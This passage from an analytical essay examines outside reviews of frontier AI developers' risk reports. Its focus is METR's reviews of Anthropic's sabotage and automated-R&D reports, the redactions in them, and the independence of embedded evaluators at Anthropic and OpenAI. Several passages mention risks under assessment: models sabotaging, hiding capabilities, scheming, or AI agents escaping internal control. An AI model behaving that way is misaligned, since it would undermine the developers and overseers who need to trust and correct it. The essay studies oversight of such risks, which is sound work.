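METR's first review was a pilot in October 2025. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful acts that a model commits on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its alignment tests for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report.

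Anthropic planned to cut some passages from the report and asked METR to comment publicly on them. METR thought the cuts were small and reasonable. The only cuts that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned differences between models, including how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this estimate with the reviewers.

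METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, though METR thought this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. The public got a better report as a result, but anyone who counts the issues in published reviews will underestimate how many the company's reports had at first.

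METR also acknowledged that it took many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It based part of its confidence on weeks of public use of the model. Anthropic had hardly any of that evidence when it wrote the report, so the two organisations reached the same rating partly for different reasons. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March. METR published a review of each version and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the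 revision.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low because Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 staff described earlier. Anthropic wrote in the system card that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how Anthropic arrived at that count.

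The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%, and five did not. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, telling METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

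The company's own records contradicted the published sentence, though the error was small. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not answer directly.

The answer scale was a bigger problem. The published result would have been the same whether all fifteen had privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%, but only 1% would support a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding an answer such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

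METR had other complaints about the survey. Its title named the threshold Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and the table with the main question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, much as the launch-week team in the first section looked for faults only in failed tests. If any of the eleven reassuring respondents had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed the five to change their answers, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

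The table lists the main problems, how seriously METR took them and whether a reader of the published documents could have found them.

| Problem | METR's grade | Visible to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic followed up only with the five people who saw more risk | Minor | Yes, in the system card |
| One of the five never gave a direct answer | Significant | No |
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | No |
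| The survey's title and labels invited reassuring answers | Minor | No |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers | Significant | Yes, from the argument itself |

So a careful outsider could have criticised the argument and wondered about the five, but could not have shown that the count was wrong. This supports the detection half of the argument.

The evidence of bias is weaker. All the problems except the coarse scale push towards a reassuring answer, as you would expect from motivated reasoning. But METR was checking a claim that the risk was very low, so it had more reason to look for faults that hid risk than for faults that exaggerated it. The same few people may also have written the title, designed the table and decided whom to contact, so the problems may not be independent.

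METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had shown that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had credibly reported otherwise after months of public use.

Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. METR sent the company a list of its disagreements on 25 March and two finished versions of the review on 27 April. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey, and wrote the second version on that assumption. By then Anthropic had a newer and more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which neither the report nor the review applied.

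### A check of the reasoning alone

Jurkovic and colleagues call their October 2026 review of the misalignment section "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators, and they had only the internal version of the August report. They made small changes after Anthropic commented, but none to their conclusions.

For example, Anthropic claims in the August report that its models are "unlikely" to be hiding strong abilities. METR could judge whether the tests described there justified that word, but could not check whether Anthropic had described them correctly. Such a review would have missed the miscounted survey answer, because METR learned of it only through correspondence with the company.

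Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment and included the result in the report. This is not peer review, because Anthropic trains Claude and the assessment is about whether Claude models can be trusted. Such a review may still reveal gaps in an argument that tired colleagues miss.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On 5 November 2026 METR published two documents about automated research at Anthropic. One was its review of the August risk report. METR accepted the report's low risk rating but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. For this work METR had the private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

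The public and private versions of the report differed on how close AI had come to doubling the pace of progress, which is what the threshold requires. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

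The public sentence was not an error on that indicator, since a speed-up of 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that the company had settled the question. METR later gave a similar estimate a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the 1.97 estimate was proportionally about as uncertain, there was about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and the best guess was 1.8, the chance was still about 25%.

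Anthropic therefore chose its public wording from the reassuring end of the defensible range. Part of that choice has an innocent explanation, since competitors could have inferred from the exact estimate how fast Anthropic was moving. It is harder to see what they would have learned from the private sentence that a factor above 2 was plausible. Anthropic could have published that sentence and kept the number secret.

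One figure just under a limit is still weak evidence of bias. Gujarat's pollution auditors looked suspicious because so many of their readings fell just below the limit. A reviewer looking for a similar pattern here would have to compare many public sentences with their private versions and count how often the public one was more reassuring. METR had both versions of the report, so it was in a position to start such a count. Someone with only the public version could not have known that any sentence was more reassuring than its private version.

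The review also appeared almost twelve weeks after the report. Until then, anyone deciding how worried to be about automated research at Anthropic had only the report's conclusion of "not yet".

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

The August report covers July, while the other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers October. An estimate of 2 for October would therefore not show that "less than 2" was wrong for July.

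Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa notes that they neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

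Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. As part of the evidence, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

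Several different speed-up figures are in circulation, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.97 | The speed-up implied by one indicator in the private August report |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The rise in Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same comparison under other reasonable assumptions |
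| 1.4 | The same comparison with models from all developers included |
| About 2 | METR's overall judgment for October, using evidence the public can't see |
| About 12 | How much faster staff said they worked with the best internal model, in informal polls |

The last figure is about people's own work, which can speed up far more than the company does. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the computers to run it. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, looked for firmer evidence of personal productivity in Anthropic's code output. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic assumptions, and assuming the new code was as good as the old, Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's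 output, but others at METR disagreed.

The unreleased models made a difference to the analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with only the public models, a reader could argue that there had been one jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change of pace. The internal scores make a lasting acceleration more likely. This evidence had been hidden from outsiders, who had the skill to use it as soon as they saw it.

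METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and stressed that this was uncertain. Even someone who accepted all of METR's central figures could dispute whether Anthropic had doubled its pace through AI. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7. If the pace went from 1 to 3, the same calculation gives about 2.1. Both cases lie within the range that would not have surprised METR, but only the second passes a factor of 2. (The calculation treats the earlier period as free of help from AI. It wasn't entirely, so the true multiples would be somewhat higher.)

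METR's team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the detection model's terms, honest disagreement on this question is large even among people with good access, so a single disagreement between Anthropic and a reviewer is weak evidence of bias.

### What Anthropic removed

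METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

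Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

That reason is plausible. If METR had explained which technique made training more efficient, a rival could have copied it. Anthropic also let METR publish a conclusion less comfortable for the company than its own August wording, which a company trying to hide the acceleration would have tried to prevent. But outsiders can't check whether each redaction was necessary. In the 2025 pilot, METR examined the redactions and vouched for them. This time it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would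 be ideal".

The redactions may also have made the acceleration look less certain than the evidence warranted, whatever Anthropic's purpose. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case for acceleration was stronger than the one it could print. He accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Legislators could then check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

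Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. Like the crime laboratory that tested only one suspect's jacket, the company influenced which questions got answered. The cancellation is not evidence that the answer would have been bad, and the company may have just found the work too burdensome.

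Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The findings may or may not have influenced that decision.

### How much five reviews can show

Anthropic volunteered for this scrutiny. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but, as Mowshowitz noted when commenting on it, had not. Developers with more to hide would probably invite less review, so METR may have found milder problems at Anthropic than it would find elsewhere. But Anthropic also publishes long, detailed risk reports, and more specific claims give reviewers more to fault.

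METR agreed that the risk was low or very low in the 2025 pilot, in both spring reviews and again in November. This is good evidence that the ratings were not wildly wrong but poor evidence that they were unbiased, because a moderate bias doesn't change the rating when the risk is tiny. For example, an unbiased estimate of 0.1% and a company estimate of 0.05% can both be rated "very low". Bias would matter more near a threshold, and the clearest disagreement between METR and Anthropic was about whether the models had crossed one.

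Five reviews are also too few for a statistical test. Suppose both sides had given percentages, and honest assessors with full access typically differed by a factor of two. By the formula in the previous section, five comparisons would reveal a bias of half a doubling (a factor of about 1.4) only about 30% of the time. In fact, the ratings were mostly in words rather than percentages, METR's access varied, and every review involved the same company and the same reviewer.

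### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, also covers several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might escape their control. METR looked at what harm the agents could do, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. It chose the question and applied it to all four companies, so no company's own report determined what METR assessed.

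The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, according to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, an assurance that readers of the November assessment did not have.

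According to a machine-generated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without a public note. This is unconfirmed, and automatic summaries sometimes get such details wrong. If it is true, a company that disliked its private report could have left, and readers would have seen an assessment of three companies with no sign of a fourth. Leaving antidepressant trials unpublished misled doctors in the same way. All four companies stayed in, but readers could not tell whether a fifth had started and left.

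Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review of the company, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This kept a veto from going unnoticed, because people would have seen that the review never appeared.

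## Outside evaluators' access and independence

An outside evaluator weakens a developer's expertise monopoly if it sees the evidence and stays free to report bad news. An evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill may only lend credibility to the developer's conclusions. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, so whether outsiders end the monopoly or become part of it now depends largely on the terms of those agreements.

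### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator is financially independent if its income depends neither on the developer nor on what it finds. It has career independence if its staff hold no shares in the developer and aren't hoping for a job there. It has independence of access if it chooses what to examine and can't lose future access because of an unwelcome finding. It has independence of publication if it can publish its findings, and the evidence for them, without permission.

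A researcher who tests a released model through an ordinary paid account has nearly all of this independence but little access. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, and they depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model, so an evaluator has to work inside the company to study them.

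An evaluator that works inside a developer usually gives up some independence of other kinds. It signs a confidentiality agreement, and the developer may insist on approving its staff. The work is also more expensive, since six people working for four months is two person-years of skilled labour, which either a donor or the developer has to pay for. An evaluator that has built its plans around inside access also has more to lose if the developer withdraws it.

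An evaluator that loses publishing rights can learn about risks that it cannot report. For example, it might find that a released model deceives its users in 3% of test tasks, and be free to publish every transcript. Working inside the company, it might then find that the unreleased successor does so in 12% of the same tasks. If it may not publish results on unreleased models, its readers will know only about the 3%.

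### What an auditor has to take on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading audits. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to accept on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with some non-public information | Much of what the company says about it |
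| AAL-2 | More internal information, and the company's practices as a whole | Less, but still a good deal |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems and processes in greater depth | Little, unless the company is set on deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that would matter to the result | Almost nothing of importance |

As a rough illustration, suppose a company claims that its monitoring software checked everything its AI agents did in August. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the company's description and try the software on some sample actions. At AAL-2, it might also interview the engineers and review logs that the company supplied. At AAL-3, it might collect logs directly from the machines. At AAL-4, it would also have to establish that no agents ran on machines it didn't know about.

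Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, and say nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels. METR's 2025 pilot review, in which it took many of Anthropic's answers on trust, belongs near the bottom of the scale. METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's records in 2026 look closer to AAL-2. But the levels describe how confident the auditor can be, so someone who reads a heavily redacted report of an AAL-2 audit also has to trust the auditor.

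An accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to let the finding lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true.

A high assurance level would still not show that a model is safe enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Even an auditor with perfect access would therefore have to rely on judgment, and if the public can't see the reasoning, the auditor's opinion is as opaque as the company's. Cotra thinks the evidence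 itself has to become public before anyone can build standards on it.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. Developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

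Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team consisted of six people with company equipment and workspace. Under the main terms, which Dmytro Sizov (2026) quotes on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, METR's staff can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic also gave up the right to veto publication.

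OpenAI named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its evaluators a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
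| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
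| Right to describe limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions | Transluce can report what access OpenAI refused, and how much that mattered |

Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, only free tokens (units of AI use), which it used mostly for data analysis. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), Transluce says it is taking no payment either, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks.

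OpenAI's other two arrangements, with METR and Goodfire, differ a good deal. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and those researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

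Under its terms, Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as a log. The rule guards against employees' mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI influence over which leads reach the public. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

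Many safety researchers said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the evaluators had narrow assignments and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said evaluators need such conversations because employees "tell you what you're missing".

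OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. But Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, so the critics are right about the promise as Altman made it. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

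The pilots still go further than earlier outside testing. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but mostly for particular abilities such as planning laboratory work. Mowshowitz points out that no law required OpenAI to give anyone access. The lack of a legal requirement is also the arrangement's weakness, because OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request from Transluce.

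Anthropic's written terms seem better, particularly on publication, but how much better depends on how the company interprets its "narrow" categories. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies, concerned about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Three weeks later, METR published its heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

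### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to set common terms so that they don't have to negotiate alone. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions with a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. AEF-1 requires, among other things, that the developer not control the evaluator's organisation or finances and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest.

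In September 2026 the forum added an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 100 signatories. It asks for five things:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no significant other business with developers, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
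- Evaluators publish their methods and the terms of their access. Developers may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Developers don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a quarrel.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

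Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce signed the letter. Eight weeks later, Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that fall short of it, with less than employee-level access and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models. That was probably better than no access, and Transluce published the shortcomings itself. But accepting these terms suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power, since OpenAI could have invited another if one had refused.

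Anthropic's choice of Accenture is also hard to reconcile with the letter. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude. In the United States, an accounting firm with a comparable stake in a client's product could not audit that client.

AEF-1 is an external standard for developers, who can't rewrite it, but for evaluators it is closer to a code they wrote for themselves. Critics have therefore examined it much as evaluators examine developers' policies.

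### Job offers, relatives and donors

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that evaluators are much less independent than AEF-1 makes them look. He starts with an invented evaluator, Andy, who co-founds an AI company with his sister. Andy gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. Their father has also invested in the AI company. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no question on the AEF-1 checklist would specifically catch any of this.

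The most concrete criticism is that the checklist's employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator can therefore truthfully answer no the day after leaving such a job, or while negotiating for one. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives real cases of evaluators with ties to AI companies. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment, and METR answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. The evidence comes from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation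 of the same model.

An AI developer's rivals can also own part of its evaluator. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose such ownership but doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, the two main American heart associations have stricter rules for such ties. A panel member with ties to a company whose drug competes with the one under discussion can take part but can't vote on that drug.

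The remaining criticisms are harder to turn into checklist questions. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues, and that no checklist can remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back. He also objects that an evaluator's donors can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three.

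*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people being audited would generally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

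### The evaluators' defence

METR best protects its independence by relying on donations and not accepting payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes the conflict that auditors have with paying clients. It also has a broader internal test for other conflicts, in which staff must imagine publishing the full details and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. This test could catch a job offer that the AEF-1 checklist misses, although METR applies it to itself.

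Another reply is that the field is too small to avoid such ties. People learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by working at a developer or alongside someone who has. If there were 200 qualified people and half had worked for one of four leading developers in the past four years, a rule excluding all recent developer employees would leave 100. Those 100 might know less about how companies run their tests.

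A narrower rule, barring people only from assessing their own former employer, would exclude far fewer people. If those 100 people came equally from the four developers, 175 would remain available for each assessment, though they would first have to sell any shares in the assessed developer's rivals. Brundage and colleagues similarly want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors, and OpenAI's protocol for its pilots includes some provision for them. The small size of the field is therefore a good reason to tolerate some past employment, but not to allow job talks during an assessment. An evaluator could ask anyone in such talks to postpone them for a few months or leave the team.

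It is also unclear which way the remaining ties bias evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Donors and friends from that movement might make an evaluator too alarmed, while shares, job offers and the hope of another invitation would make it too lenient. These pressures could cancel out, but that can't be relied on, and readers can't tell from a list of ties which one mattered more.

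METR's published work offers some evidence against capture, since its assessment of Anthropic's pace of research was less comfortable for the company than Anthropic's own wording. Bak-Coleman would reply that one good report doesn't settle the matter, because the objection concerns the structure and whether the public can reasonably trust it. To support the objection about trust, critics need only show that a fair-minded outsider has grounds for doubt, which is almost the same standard METR uses in its own test.

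### Sharing an office with the company

Evaluators who work inside a company for months may also come to see things as its staff do, even without a bribe or a job offer. They hear the company's explanations every day and learn how hard the staff work, and criticism in their report would hurt people they have lunch with.

In a 2007 study of 257 American auditors, Michael Bamber and Venkataraman Iyer found that those who identified more strongly with a client were more likely to give way to it in a dispute over its accounts. Experienced auditors, and those who identified strongly with their profession, were less likely to give way. The study was a survey, so it can't show that identification caused the leniency.

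Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the government examiners who work inside large banks, but working inside a bank does not guarantee independence from it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its examiners had not acted on the risks. Beim's 2009 report described a culture of deference to the banks, and some of the people he interviewed spoke of regulatory capture. These examiners had legal powers and public salaries, and METR's team has neither.

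AI evaluators also lack the professional identity that seems to protect auditors. Accountants have exams, a code of ethics and colleagues who would think less of them for giving in to a client. Evaluators are building something similar through the forum, but the group is new and its members socialise with developers' staff, so it can't yet exert the same pressure. Rotating embedded staff would help, as would a second, outside team that reads the findings before the embedded team explains them. Both need more people than evaluators currently have.

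### When silence counts as bad news

An argument from economics makes control over publication look less important. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a seller will tend to reveal all the facts a buyer could check, because the buyer will assume the worst about anything withheld.

Suppose 100 AI companies each receive an honest safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with 20 companies at each grade. Each can publish its grade or say nothing, but can't lie. If nobody published, the public would assume an average grade of 3. Companies with a 4 or 5 would then publish to set themselves apart. That leaves silent companies with an average of 2, so those with a 3 also publish. The average among the silent falls to 1.5, and those with a 2 publish as well. Only the companies with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so the public can infer that any silent company has a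 1.

The argument holds only if the public knows that a silent company could have published. When companies can redact results for security or trade secrecy, the public can't know this. Suppose half the companies at each grade have an honest reason not to publish. If the other half publish only grades of 3 and above, 70 companies stay silent: 10 each with grades 3, 4 and 5, and 20 each with grades 1 and 2. Their average grade is (10 × 12 + 20 × 3) / 70, or about 2.6. If the public judges silent companies by this average, a company with a 2 that could publish prefers to keep quiet, and a company with a 1 is taken to be better than a 2. The economist Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the cost of helping competitors can have a similar effect, since it gives companies with mediocre results a reason not to publish.

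People may also be too trusting without such an excuse. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, players with low numbers often kept them secret, and the players guessing the hidden numbers didn't guess low enough. They might have learned to with practice and feedback, but the public gets little feedback on AI risk.

An evaluator's right to describe redactions partly offsets the harm they do. Readers needn't hold a redaction against the company if METR says it protected a real trade secret, but they can again suspect the worst if METR calls it unjustified or conspicuously refuses to vouch for it. The same applies to Apollo's right to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If readers trust the evaluator, the right to describe such limits may be more useful to them than a slightly narrower list of redactions.

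Developers would find it harder to use secrecy as an excuse for withholding a report from a reader who had no commercial interest and would keep it confidential. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic told Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, that it would not share METR's unredacted report because the contents could speed up other developers if they became public. Byrne replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for the report in confidence within a week. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse, such as the risk of a leak. The committee would still need help to interpret the report.

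### Paying and choosing evaluators through a third party

Developers could protect evaluators' income by all paying into a common fund, which would pay evaluators regardless of what they find. Brundage and colleagues say alternatives to payment by the audited company urgently need exploring. A fund would also reduce the reliance on donors that concerns Bak-Coleman. It would not remove the influence of job offers from developers, and an evaluator could still fear losing access after a harsh report.

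Evaluators have less reason to fear losing access if someone other than the developer assigns them, as in the Gujarat experiment. If a developer disliked METR's report, a lottery or a public official would still decide whether METR returned. Developers also couldn't shop for a lenient evaluator. A lottery would be crude with only a handful of qualified organisations, because a specialist in biological weapons can't replace one in hidden reasoning. An official who matches evaluators to tasks might do better, with a rule against sending the same team too many times in a row.

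Someone would need the authority to impose all this. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models. Nobody yet knows what terms it will choose, but a public body could set terms that a single evaluator can't win in a negotiation.

### Inspectors and peers in nuclear power

American nuclear plants have both resident government inspectors and a system of peer review. Supporters of embedded evaluation often point to the inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually bases at least two at each site, and they can enter any part of the plant without warning. Plants pay most of the NRC's costs through compulsory fees, but the government employs the inspectors and decides where they work. The NRC normally moves them after at most seven years, partly to keep them from growing too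 close to the plant's staff.

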